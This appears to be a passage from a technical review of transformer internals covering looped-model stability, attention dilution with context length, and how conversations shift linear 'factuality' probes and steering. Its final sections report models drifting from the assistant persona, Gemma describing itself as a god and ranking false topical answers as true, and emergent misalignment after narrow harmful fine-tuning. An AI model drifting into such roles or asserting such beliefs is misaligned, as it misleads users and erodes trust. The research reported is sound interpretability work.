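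The factor 0.24 is the spectral radius Blayney and colleagues measured for the part of Huginn's adapter that acts on the state. Their experiments with untrained 12-layer models also suggest that the input helps models settle. The models settled under most normalisation schemes when the input was added at every loop, but under none without it. Ouro's scheme was unstable even with the input.

*Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* (Kim, 2026) gives another reason a pre-norm loop may not settle. At a fixed point, the blocks' outputs must add up to zero in all $d$ coordinates. With layer normalisation, those outputs don't depend on the average of the state's coordinates, so only $d-1$ numbers can be adjusted to meet these $d$ conditions. An isolated fixed point is therefore rare unless the loop also shrinks the old state slightly.

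Shrinking the old state on each loop does not guarantee convergence, because the blocks' output also depends on that state. If the loop keeps 0.9 of the state and the blocks add a response with slope 0.2, the total slope is 1.1. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) therefore distinguishes the spectral radius of the retained part from that of the full Jacobian, which is generally larger. Kim trained 15 small networks that all kept 0.9 of their state and reached 100 percent accuracy on a simple decision task, but their long-run behaviour still differed, mostly because of their random initial weights. In one network, strong enough evidence made a fixed point unstable, and nearby states then circled without settling, initially about once every 42 loops.

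Settling could even harm Ouro. The prompt enters Ouro only as the starting state, and a loop that settles loses information about where it started. If Ouro had a single stable fixed point that attracted every path, all prompts of the same length would end in the same state. Several fixed points could preserve some distinctions between prompts, but small differences would still disappear. In Huginn, the prompt helps determine where the fixed point is, so the final state can still depend on the prompt after the effect of the random starting state has disappeared.

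### Running more loops than in training

Blayney and colleagues isolated the effect of stability by training small Parcae models that differed only in how much of the old state each loop kept. Training used 8 loops on average and never more than 16. When each loop kept a quarter of the old state, perplexity stayed steady well beyond 16 loops. When each loop kept all of the old state, the states continued to grow, the attention profile across layers drifted, and perplexity rose outside the training range.

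Over Ouro's first eight loops, each layer's attention remains similar from one loop to the next. Yet the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 75.2 percent with four loops to 58.2 percent with eight (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*).

Yang and colleagues tried to prevent this decline with a training method called STARS. It varies the number of loops during training and adds a penalty on an estimate of the Jacobian's spectral radius. In a small model that adds four-digit numbers, STARS kept accuracy at 100 percent for every number of loops they tested. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks when they applied STARS to Ouro.

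| Model | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 64.5 | 67.4 | 55.1 |
| Ouro-1.4B, ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3 | 70.5 | 53.0 |
| Ouro-1.4B, STARS | 66.9 | 74.2 | 65.6 |

STARS makes the decline smaller but does not remove it. Part of the improvement at eight loops may come from its training, which used anywhere from 1 to 16 loops. But varying the number of loops without the penalty generally led to a faster decline, so the penalty seems to help.

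It is less clear that the penalty works by reducing the spectral radius. Yang and colleagues estimate the radius with one step of power iteration, so temporary growth from a non-normal matrix also affects the estimate. For the earlier example matrix with both eigenvalues equal to 0.5 and a 10 above the diagonal, one step from the vector $(0,1)$ gives an estimate of about 1.0, twice the true value. The penalty may therefore suppress some of the short-lived amplification that they wanted to allow.

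The evidence that settling improves answers within the normal number of loops is weaker. In *Part I*, a report on the design of looped models, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared a Huginn-style model with an Ouro-style model of the same size, trained on the same data. The Huginn-style model did better overall, but the two designs differ in more than their long-run behaviour, so settling may not be the reason.

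### Does oscillation help, or only delay settling?

A loop can also circle a fixed point for a long time. Take the rule $x\to -1.1x+4.2$, which has a fixed point at 2. Each step switches sides and increases the distance by 10 percent. Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, remove such oscillations by moving only part of the way to each new state:

$$x_{t+1}=\eta f(x_t)+(1-\eta)x_t$$

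With $\eta=0.5$, the slope changes from −1.1 to −0.05 and the path settles almost at once. The fixed point stays at 2. Damping can't help if the slope is +1.1, because the damped slope is still above 1. The FPRM model stops looping when its state has nearly stopped changing, so it can run more loops on harder puzzles.

Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, asked whether the oscillation helps solve the puzzle. Near a correct Sudoku solution, the slowest-decaying part of FPRM's motion usually alternated from side to side, and its effect on the rest of the state delayed settling. Factoring it out reduced the median settling time from 218 to 162 layer evaluations.

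The same kind of motion may be useful earlier in the process. When Park and Rusch halved the alternating part of each update before the answer had stabilised, final accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.6 to 13.1). Halving it after the answer had stabilised had no effect. As a control, they removed the same amount of energy from an early motion that did not alternate, and accuracy fell by 1.1 points (interval 0 to 2.8). The intervals overlap, so the evidence that the early oscillation helps is only suggestive.

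Park and Rusch then built a model, QRR, in which part of each token's state can rotate without affecting the answer. The test for when to stop looping excludes this rotation. On Sudoku, QRR stopped after a median of 27 loops, compared with 122 for FPRM. The table gives accuracy in percent and includes HRM, an earlier model with two coupled loops.

| Model | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | Maze-Unique | Mini-ARC |
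|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 55.4 | 74.5 | 51.9 | 56.4 |
| FPRM, released version | 91.5 | 86.4 | – | – |
| FPRM, retrained by Park and Rusch | 83.7 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 57.1 |
| QRR | 97.9 | 85.8 | 97.0 | 62.4 |

These scores don't show whether oscillation is useful, because QRR still has oscillations that can affect the answer and also carries momentum from one update to the next. Without momentum, its Sudoku accuracy was 87.8 percent, lower than the released FPRM's.

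### What carries over to ordinary transformers

An ordinary stack has no fixed points or cycles in this sense, because the next layer may change a state that one layer leaves unchanged. Its Lyapunov exponents are also averages over a limited number of different steps. Long-run results apply more directly to models that share weights across layers, such as ALBERT, where repeated passes eventually merged the temporary clusters of tokens.

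The accounting by sublayer carries over to repeated layers, since logarithms of stretches add up in any stack. Some of the organisation of attention also carries over. Blayney and colleagues measured how evenly attention spreads at each layer, and compared the profile within a loop with the profile across a whole ordinary model. The correlation was 0.89 for Retrofitted Llama, which is unsurprising because it started from an ordinary Llama model. It was still 0.81 for Parcae and 0.47 for Ouro, both of which had looped from the start of training.

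Huginn was the exception, with a correlation of −0.24. Blayney and colleagues suggest that its repeated normalisation of the residual stream prevents massive activations. When they switched off the feed-forward block that creates massive activations in Retrofitted Llama, its attention profile no longer resembled that of an ordinary model. This supports the view that massive activations also help to organise attention across the layers of ordinary transformers.

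Text generation also applies the same network repeatedly, but each run adds a token to the context. Repeating layers, as described here, updates the hidden states while the text stays the same, so a model that repeats a phrase endlessly has not reached this kind of fixed point.

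## What does a longer context do to attention?

Each generated token makes the context longer, but an attention head always divides a total weight of one among the tokens. If its scores stay within a fixed range, even the best match eventually receives almost no weight. Researchers call this attention dilution. The usual remedy is to increase the scores as the context grows. Mathematicians have derived three different rates for this increase from different assumptions about how closely the other tokens compete with the best match. Experiments on trained models suggest that this competition matters more than length, at least for finding a fact in a text.

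### Why the weights shrink

Suppose a token scores 1 with itself and 0.5 with every other token, and the head multiplies all scores by $\beta$, the inverse temperature of the clustering models. Among $n$ tokens, its weight on itself is

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+(n-1)e^{0.5\beta}}=\frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-0.5\beta}}$$

With $\beta=5$, this weight is about 0.11 for $n=100$, 0.012 for $n=1{,}000$ and 0.00012 for $n=100{,}000$. Each competitor gets 8 percent as much weight as the best match, but together the competitors get nearly all the attention. If $\beta$ instead grows as $2\ln n$, each competitor gets $1/n$ as much weight as the best match, and the best match's weight stays near one half at any length. Under a causal mask, $n$ counts the tokens up to the current one, so dilution affects late tokens more than early ones.

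*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos et al., 2024) proves that attention in ordinary transformers must eventually dilute as the context grows. With a finite vocabulary, each head's scores stay within a fixed range however long the text is. If the highest score exceeds the lowest by $\delta$ in a context of $n$ tokens, no token can receive more than $e^{\delta}/n$ of the attention. This limit still applies with rotary encoding, because rotating a query or key preserves its length.

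At practical lengths, this limit matters for only some heads. Veličković and colleagues ran a code file of about 4,000 tokens through Gemma 2B. The spread $\delta$ averaged 5.69 across heads, and a head with that spread could give no token more than about 7 percent of its attention. A head with the largest spread, 14.78, could still give 99 percent of its attention to one token among 32,768 if all the others had the lowest score. In Gemma 7B the average was similar, but the largest spread was 32.74.

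### The critical scale

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, calculate how quickly $\beta$ has to grow. They set the query, key and value matrices to the identity and give every pair of tokens the same cosine similarity $\rho$. With $\beta=\gamma\ln n$, the exponentials become powers of $n$. A token's own term in the softmax is $n^{\gamma}$, and the other terms add up to about $n^{1+\gamma\rho}$. Its weight on itself is therefore about

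$$\frac{1}{1+n^{\,1-\gamma(1-\rho)}}$$

The exponent changes sign at $\gamma=1/(1-\rho)$, which is 2 when $\rho=0.5$. With 10,000 tokens, the weight is about 0.01 for $\gamma=1$, 0.5 for $\gamma=2$ and 0.99 for $\gamma=3$. This transition becomes more abrupt as the context grows.

Below the critical value, every token receives nearly the same average of all the tokens. Without a residual connection, a single attention layer would make them all point in one direction, an extreme case of rank collapse. Above the critical value, each token receives its own vector, so attention leaves it almost unchanged. At the critical value, each token receives half its own vector and half the common average, which raises the similarity from $\rho$ to $4\rho/(1+3\rho)$.

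The residual connection softens the collapse by adding the old state back. If that state has length $r$, the similarity below the critical value approaches

$$\frac{\rho\,(1+r)^2}{r^2+2r\rho+\rho}$$

as the context grows. The table gives the limiting similarity after one layer when tokens start at $\rho=0.5$.

| Scale | No residual connection | $r=1$ | $r=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below critical ($\gamma<2$) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
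| Critical ($\gamma=2$) | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Above critical ($\gamma>2$) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A residual stream with a large norm greatly reduces how much any one layer contracts the token representations, just as it slows clustering in pre-norm models. The contraction still accumulates, because each layer starts with the more similar representations that the previous layer produced.

Dilution also makes attention's output less sensitive to small changes in its input. When attention is nearly uniform over $n$ tokens, a change to one token is divided by about $n$ in each output, so the squared changes across all $n$ outputs add up to about $1/n$ of the original squared change. Chen and colleagues prove that below the critical scale, the average squared stretch of the attention Jacobian falls to zero as $n$ grows, leaving only the copy of the change carried by the residual connection.

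Equal similarity between all tokens is a strong assumption, since it requires about as many dimensions as tokens. Chen and colleagues therefore also allow similarities to vary within a range, and the critical scale is still proportional to $\ln n$. A useful middle regime appears when each token has a group of close neighbours. Suppose each of 10,000 tokens has 100 neighbours at similarity 0.8 and the rest are at 0.2. With $\gamma=1.5$, about 85 percent of a token's attention goes to its neighbours, 13 percent to itself and 2 percent to everything else.

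### Why other models give a different scale

The logarithm comes from assuming that the best match keeps a fixed lead over its competitors. With random scores, the lead changes with $n$. *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* treats scores as Gaussian random numbers, which suits a network with random initial weights. In the simplest case, the scores are independent with variance 1. The highest of $n$ scores is then about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, and the softmax denominator averages $n e^{\beta^2/2}$. The best token's term, $e^{\beta\sqrt{2\ln n}}$, becomes as large as this average when

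$$\beta=\sqrt{2\ln n}$$

From 1,000 to 100,000 tokens, $\beta$ has to rise only from 3.7 to 4.8, because a larger sample also contains a higher top score.

The full theory includes correlated scores, feed-forward blocks and residual connections. It predicts which 60-layer BERT-style models can train. Models that started with near-uniform or extremely concentrated attention failed to learn. The trainable models had small query and key weights and strong residual connections. A strong enough residual connection can therefore make a scale below the critical value workable, at least at the start of training.

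Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, instead scatter keys at random over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, around a fixed query. Only keys whose cosine with the query is within about $1/\beta$ of 1 get a weight comparable to the best match. These keys lie within a distance of about $\beta^{-1/2}$ of the query. Since the sphere's surface has $d-1$ dimensions, their expected number is about $n\beta^{-(d-1)/2}$. The critical scale is where this number is about one:

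$$\beta\approx n^{2/(d-1)}$$

When $\beta$ is above the critical scale, the closest key takes all the attention. At the critical scale, a handful of keys share it, and below that scale the head averages over more and more keys as the context grows. If $\beta$ still keeps growing, those keys get closer to the query, so the output does not become an average of the whole text. Falling below the critical scale is therefore much less harmful here than in the equal-similarity model. With the value matrix set to the identity, the average also pulls tokens gently toward denser regions, a milder form of clustering.

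| Assumption about the competitors | Critical $\beta$ grows like | Increase from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All equally similar, a fixed distance behind the best match | $\ln n$ | 1.67 times |
| Independent Gaussian scores | $\sqrt{\ln n}$ | 1.29 times |
| Random keys on a sphere in 5 dimensions | $n^{1/2}$ | 10 times |

The power law would require rapid growth only in low dimensions. With $d=128$, a common size for an attention head, the same formula gives an increase of just 7.5 percent. The formula would also not yet be accurate with 100,000 random keys, because the closest one typically has a cosine below 0.4 with the query. The law is more relevant if a head's keys lie near a surface with few dimensions, because the dimension of that surface replaces $d-1$.

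Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, derive the critical scale for any set of scores. Let $N(t)$ be the number of tokens with scores within $t$ of the best one, including the best one. The critical scale is

$$\Lambda=\max_{t>0}\frac{\ln N(t)}{t}$$

If $\beta$ grows more slowly than $\Lambda$, the difference between the two largest weights vanishes, and if it grows faster, one token receives all the attention. In the opening example, $N(t)$ jumps from 1 to $n$ at $t=0.5$, so $\Lambda=2\ln n$. The right scale therefore depends on how many tokens score almost as well as the best one, not only on context length.

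### Scaling in deployed models

Some Qwen models multiply their attention scores by $\ln n/\ln n_{\text{train}}$ once the context length $n$ exceeds the training length $n_{\text{train}}$. For a model trained at 8,192 tokens, this increases the scores by only 15 percent at 32,768 tokens. In the equal-similarity model, that increase would be enough to hold a weight at one half that would otherwise fall to 0.2.

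*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) proposes SSMax, which multiplies scores by $s\ln n$, where each head learns its own $s$. Nakanishi found that it speeds up pretraining and improves retrieval from long contexts. Models that adopt it during or after pretraining gain some of the benefit. YaRN, a method for extending a model's context, multiplies both queries and keys by a factor that grows with $\ln n$, so the scores grow like $(\ln n)^2$.

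Chen and colleagues' theorem supports the logarithm in Qwen and SSMax. They present it as a justification for both Qwen and YaRN, but in their model, YaRN's $(\ln n)^2$ eventually exceeds the critical scale, and attention stops mixing tokens.

In practice, a faster increase than Qwen's can work better. Hayase and Karakida varied the exponent $\xi$ in $(\ln n)^{\xi}$ for Qwen-7B-Chat, which has a training length of 8,192. The best exponent they tried was 2.5 at 16,384 tokens and 2 at 32,768. Applying the formula for $\Lambda$ to the model's attention scores gave exponents of about 2.3 and 1.75, respectively. For a 124-million-parameter GPT model that learned its own multiplier for each position up to 1,024, the attention scores gave exponents of 0.52 to 0.69, while the learned multipliers gave exponents of 0.35 to 0.46.

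These results are good evidence that no single exponent suits every model, but the exact exponents may not hold at other lengths. Between 8,192 and 32,768 tokens, an exponent of 1 on $\ln n$ increases the scores by only 15 percent, and an exponent of 2 by 33 percent. Hayase and Karakida also left out the constant term that Nakanishi had used when fitting learned multipliers. A multiplier of $\ln n+7$ is logarithmic, but between 64 and 1,024 tokens it grows about as fast as $(\ln n)^{0.43}$.

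### Does length itself hurt trained models?

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid a sentence giving "the secret code of the river" in a long context and asked for the code. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy stayed between 0.96 and 1.00 with up to 32,768 tokens of neutral filler, such as random words or one repeated sentence. When sentences giving codes for various nouns replaced the filler, accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.21 at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

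The drop overstates the effect of competition on attention, because some of these sentences gave a different code for the same noun. Nothing marked which code was correct, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. Contexts of 32,768 tokens contained about 50 such conflicts on average. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens without a conflict, accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 despite the similar sentences. Every context of 4,096 tokens or more contained a conflict, so the experiment doesn't show how well the model handles similar sentences without conflicts at those lengths.

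Liu also measured attention to the correct sentence in the eight heads that attended to it most in a short context. Across five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, the sentence's share of attention was 51 to 77 percent in the short context and 17 to 31 percent among competing sentences. The logarithm of this share explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in loss, while the logarithm of length explained at most 8 percent. In contexts without conflicts, attention explained only 2 to 10 percent. An ambiguous question would divide attention and raise the loss, so the strong overall correlation does not show that lost attention causes the errors.

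Length can also cause errors without dilution. When Liu hid the neutral filler from attention but kept the original token positions, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy at 32,768 tokens fell to about 0.5. Liu attributes this to long gaps between positions, which did not occur in training. In the sphere model, rotary encoding changes only a constant in the critical regime. The sphere model describes how attention weights are distributed and can't predict whether learned weights will work with unfamiliar positions.

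Training on longer sequences appears to counteract some of the dilution. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compared models at the same evaluation length and found lower attention entropy in those trained on longer sequences. Entropy also differs greatly between heads. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) found some heads whose entropy stays below about 0.00001, which means one token gets practically all the attention, and others whose entropy varies with the query.

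Attention in a trained model can still be almost uniform. In a transformer that forecasts time series, *Retrieval Mechanisms Surpass Long-Context Scaling in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) measured attention entropy at 95.2 percent of its maximum for 336 time steps and 98.9 percent for 3,000. Attention spread evenly over about 254 and 2,750 steps, respectively, would have the same entropy. Jaca and colleagues found much lower entropy ratios in a language model.

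### Sinks, normalised queries and short windows

Attention sinks can keep a head from averaging the whole text, but a sink with a fixed score advantage also loses weight as the context grows. A sink that scores 10 above every other token gets 96 percent of the attention among 1,000 tokens and only 18 percent among 100,000. Relevant tokens also compete with the sink for attention. *FocuSFT* (2026) found that after standard fine-tuning, only 13.5 percent of attention went to the content of the context. A training method designed to counter dilution raised this to 41.4 percent.

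Models with stronger attention sinks can still use long contexts well. *Cracks in the Foundation* (Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, 2026) trained 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same data, then extended their context in the same way. Scores on HELMET, a set of long-context tasks, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4 at 32,000 tokens. Models with stronger sinks tended to score higher ($R^2=0.38$). Models with higher attention entropy also tended to score higher, which seems to contradict the idea that sharper attention is better.

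A single design choice, normalising queries and keys, may explain both correlations. In these models, that normalisation reduced sinks, entropy, and attention to a relevant passage hidden in a long document. Replacing it with ordinary pre-norm in the Olmo 3 design raised the HELMET score by 6 points, though this also meant normalising each block's input instead of its output. Normalising queries and keys limits how far apart attention scores can be, which could make dilution worse, but Bertsch and colleagues did not test this explanation.

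Limiting the number of visible tokens also has drawbacks. When three of every four layers could attend only to the last 4,096 tokens, dilution in those layers could not increase beyond that length, but the HELMET score fell by one or two points on average. It fell by about nine points in models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share the same keys and values.

The prediction that dilution makes tokens more alike has been tested less in trained models. Chen and colleagues confirmed it for random vectors passing through a single attention layer. *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* reports that token similarity closely followed the paper's theory in a BERT model that still had its random initial weights.

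## How does the content of the context change what representations mean?

Researchers often interpret a direction in a model's hidden states as a concept, such as whether a statement is true. In Gemma 3 27B, one such direction separates true answers from false ones at the start of a conversation. By the end, it can rank false answers about the conversation's topic above true ones, while still ranking answers about general facts correctly. The evidence suggests the model has taken on a role rather than acquired a lasting belief, but the direction may have measured something other than truth from the start.

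Because the causal mask keeps earlier hidden states fixed, these changes appear only in the states of later questions and answers.

### Fitting a "factuality" direction

A linear probe scores a hidden state with a weighted sum of its coordinates, and the weights define a direction. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted such a probe to yes-or-no questions like "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They ran each question through the model twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the hidden state at the answer token. Logistic regression found the direction that best separated correct answers from incorrect ones. "Yes" and "No" were correct equally often, so the probe could not separate them by the word alone.

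The first version of the probe failed when a prompt announced "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers. By the third turn, the probe scored false answers to new questions higher than true ones. A direction fitted to ethical questions flipped in the same way. Without the prompt, the true answer was also the one the model was expected to give, so the probe could have learned to detect either the true answer or the expected one.

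Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data and kept labelling the answers by the facts. A probe that tracked the expected answer would get these examples wrong. They used the improved probe for the rest of the main experiments and summarised its scores $\phi$ as a margin:

$$\text{margin}=\sum_q\big[\phi(q,a^+)-\phi(q,a^-)\big]$$

Here $a^+$ is the true answer to question $q$ and $a^-$ is the false one. If the probe scores them 3 and −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation lowers both scores by 4, the question still adds 5, but if it changes them to −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3. A negative margin therefore means that the probe scores false answers higher than true ones overall, not just that all the scores have fallen.

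### General facts stay, topical ones flip

Lampinen and colleagues then replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. One was a published dialogue about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, the model explained the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. In both cases, the margin for general facts stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the topic became negative. The model's accuracy changed in a similar way.

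| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite-day prompt | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The answer labelled true for "Do you experience qualia?" is "no", which some philosophers would dispute. The chakra questions are less ambiguous, and their margin also flipped.

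A similar conversation with Gemma itself had much the same effect as the replayed one. This is unsurprising, because a transformer computes hidden states from the tokens in its context and keeps no separate record of who wrote them.

Stories had a much weaker effect than the conversations. When the model's earlier reply was a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin barely changed. It changed somewhat more when the story was about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious.

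The changes can also reverse quickly. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the factuality scores swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. After the chakra conversation, Lampinen and colleagues added one exchange in which the user asked for a review and the model criticised its earlier answers. The topic margin recovered substantially but did not become clearly positive.

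These results come from only a few conversations. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. The opposite-day result also appeared in Qwen3 14B, but that model answered the consciousness questions at chance even without a conversation, so the main experiment could not be repeated on it.

### Steering can reverse too

Steering means adding a multiple of a chosen vector to the hidden states to change the model's output. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction that predicted, at the token just before the answer, whether the correct answer was "yes". Without a conversation, steering along this direction pushed the model towards "yes" on every kind of question. After the chakra conversation, the same steering pushed it towards "no" on the chakra questions, but after the consciousness conversation it still pushed towards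 "yes". This direction was fitted at a different token than the factuality direction, so the experiment does not show whether the factuality direction influences answers.

This reversal conflicts with a simple theory of how steering and context combine. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe both as changes in the model's belief in a concept $c$, such as a persona, relative to its absence $c'$. Given a context $x$, Bayes' rule says

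$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=\log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')}+\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}$$

In their theory, steering changes the first term on the right, the prior odds, and the context supplies the second, the evidence. They assume that steering adds an amount proportional to its strength $m$, and that $N$ examples add evidence proportional to a power of $N$. The log-odds then have the form

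$$b+a\,m+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Suppose $b=-6$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$. Without steering, the probability of the persona is 0.12 after 16 examples, 0.5 after 36 and 0.88 after 64. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds reduces the number of examples needed to reach a probability of 0.5 from 36 to 16.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 3.1 8B by giving the model up to 128 examples of answers that matched a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. The predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 at steering strengths left out of the fit. But if $a$ is constant, a steering vector always pushes in the same direction, and the chakra result shows that this cannot hold for every vector and context.

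### Learning a graph from the context

A context can also give familiar words new relationships. In "ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations", Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "bird" on a grid and gave Llama 3.1 8B the sequence of words from a random walk between neighbours. They averaged each word's hidden states over the latest 50 tokens. As the walk got longer, the first two principal components of these averages took on the shape of the grid.

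To measure this, they used the Dirichlet energy, which is low when neighbouring words have similar representations:

$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average state of word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy at predicting a valid next word began to rise rapidly.

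The new structure doesn't always replace the old one. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the first two principal components kept the ordinary order from Monday to Sunday, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model still followed the new ring when predicting the next day.

They suggest that the model implicitly searches for a low-energy arrangement. However, mixing each word with the one before it would also lower the energy. Suppose the words on a large ring start as unit vectors at right angles to one another, and attention adds the previous word's vector to each state. Each word's average state is then its own vector plus half of each neighbour's. The squared distance between these averages is 1 for neighbours and 3 for distant words, so the ring structure appears without any search. Mixing alone would not explain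 why accuracy rises later. In a preliminary test, changing the states along the main components affected the model's predictions, so the geometry probably has some function.

That function seems to be limited. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found the same geometry in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B. The models reliably continued a walk placed at the start of their own reply but struggled when it was in the user's message, even though the geometry was about equally good in both cases. The only obvious difference was that a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the prediction when it was in the user's message.

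In a second task, the models had to learn a rule such as "move two steps down the grid" from examples. Their accuracy reached only about 40 percent on a grid of 16 words and was generally lower on larger grids. When the prompt listed the words' coordinates, some models exceeded 75 percent. The words' states reflected the grid less accurately in the examples than in the walk. A probe can therefore find structure in one part of a text that the model fails to use in another.

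### When token paths get straighter

Context can also change the shape of a token path. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini and colleagues measured how sharply these paths turn in Gemma 2 27B. They used the same turning angle as for depth paths, but with steps from token to token. With $C^p$ as the average angle at layer $p$, and $C^0$ as the average at the first layer, the straightening is

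$$S^p=C^0-C^p$$

If the average angle is 110 degrees at the first layer and 100 degrees at a later one, the straightening is 10 degrees.

One hypothesis is that straighter paths help the model predict the next token by extrapolation, which means repeating the last step. If all steps have length $s$ and the path turns by an angle $\theta$, the error of this prediction is $2s\sin(\theta/2)$. Predicting no movement gives an error of $s$, so extrapolation is better only when $\theta$ is below 60 degrees. Paths through independent random points turn by about 120 degrees on average, so a path can straighten considerably from that level and still turn too sharply for extrapolation to be better than predicting no movement.

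The main experiment used random walks on a 6 by 6 grid of common words. A five-word test walk followed each random walk, and was valid on the grid but had not appeared in the context. As the context grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, the model gave higher scores (logits) to valid neighbours, and the test walks became straighter in layers 15 to 25. Across context lengths, average straightening correlated at 0.99 with the neighbours' logits and at 0.87 with the gap between the logits of neighbours and other words.

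These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from averages at just five context lengths. Any two quantities that rise with length will be highly correlated. For instance, the numbers 1 to 5 have a correlation of 0.98 with their squares.

Controls make it unlikely that the model only copied earlier transitions, as an induction head would. Including the test walk once near the start of the context made almost no difference. In another experiment, the walk moved between 16 hidden positions, each of which could produce any of four words from one category, such as animals or food. The model partly predicted word pairs that the context had left out, and those paths straightened too, but similarities between the words learned in training could have helped.

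Question-and-answer examples did not follow the pattern. When the model learned to name countries' capitals, the tokens between question and answer ("A:" on a new line) became steadily straighter with more examples. The question tokens became less straight after the first example, and the answer tokens did not change significantly. With riddles, the answer tokens became less straight after eight examples.

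Hosseini and colleagues suggest that models straighten the paths of representations for predictable continuations but use other mechanisms to map a question to its answer. This makes sense, because "Riga" does not continue a path through "Latvia" the way the next word continues a walk. The researchers didn't alter the paths to test whether predictions would change, so straightening could be a by-product of successful prediction rather than a cause of it.

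Regularity in a context also affects how attention connects its tokens. In *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations*, Bao, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 3B sequences of numbers that were constant, periodic or chaotic. They treated attention weights as connections in a graph and measured how much the hidden states differed between connected tokens, using a version of Dirichlet energy.

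As the context grew from 100 to 2,000 tokens, the sequences became easier to tell apart. Constant and periodic sequences produced well-connected graphs on which hidden states varied smoothly, while chaotic ones produced more separate clusters. Sequences that repeated every 64 numbers at first had similar connectivity to chaotic ones. They began to diverge at about 400 tokens, when the model had seen about three full periods (each number and its comma took two tokens). Shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the differences between sequences, which shows that the order of the numbers mattered, not just which numbers appeared.

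### Belief, role or a misleading probe?

Lampinen and colleagues think their results reflect role-playing. The scripted argument is their best evidence, because a stable belief should not reverse each time the other side speaks. The weak effect of stories also fits this explanation, since the model is not answering as one of the characters. The similarity between replayed conversations and Gemma's own is weaker evidence, because a change of belief could depend on the same tokens.

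Work on personas makes the role account more plausible. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles and averaged the hidden states of their replies. Subtracting the average for the roles from the average for the default assistant gives a direction they call the Assistant Axis. Models stayed near the assistant end during coding and how-to questions, but drifted away after emotional disclosures and requests to reflect on their own processes. The consciousness conversation involves that kind of reflection, so it probably moves Gemma along this axis too. Lu and colleagues reduced harmful replies by keeping the hidden states within their normal range along the axis. If the same intervention prevented the factuality margin from flipping, that would be strong evidence for the role account.

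A persona can shift truth-probe scores on contested questions in a predictable direction. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) applied truth and morality probes to eight models and compared the scores of controversial statements under different personas. All but one of the statistically significant differences it plots were in the expected direction.

However, playing a role doesn't always change truth probe scores much. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical figures such as Darwin. With a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B identified as the character in every test, but the probes still scored false statements the character would have believed as mostly false. Fine-tuning the model on the character's answers raised these statements' scores by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones 1. When challenged,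 the fine-tuned model defended such claims 14 percent of the time.

The probes could detect larger changes. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes it behave badly more generally. Scores for false statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities rose by 0.28 on the same scale.

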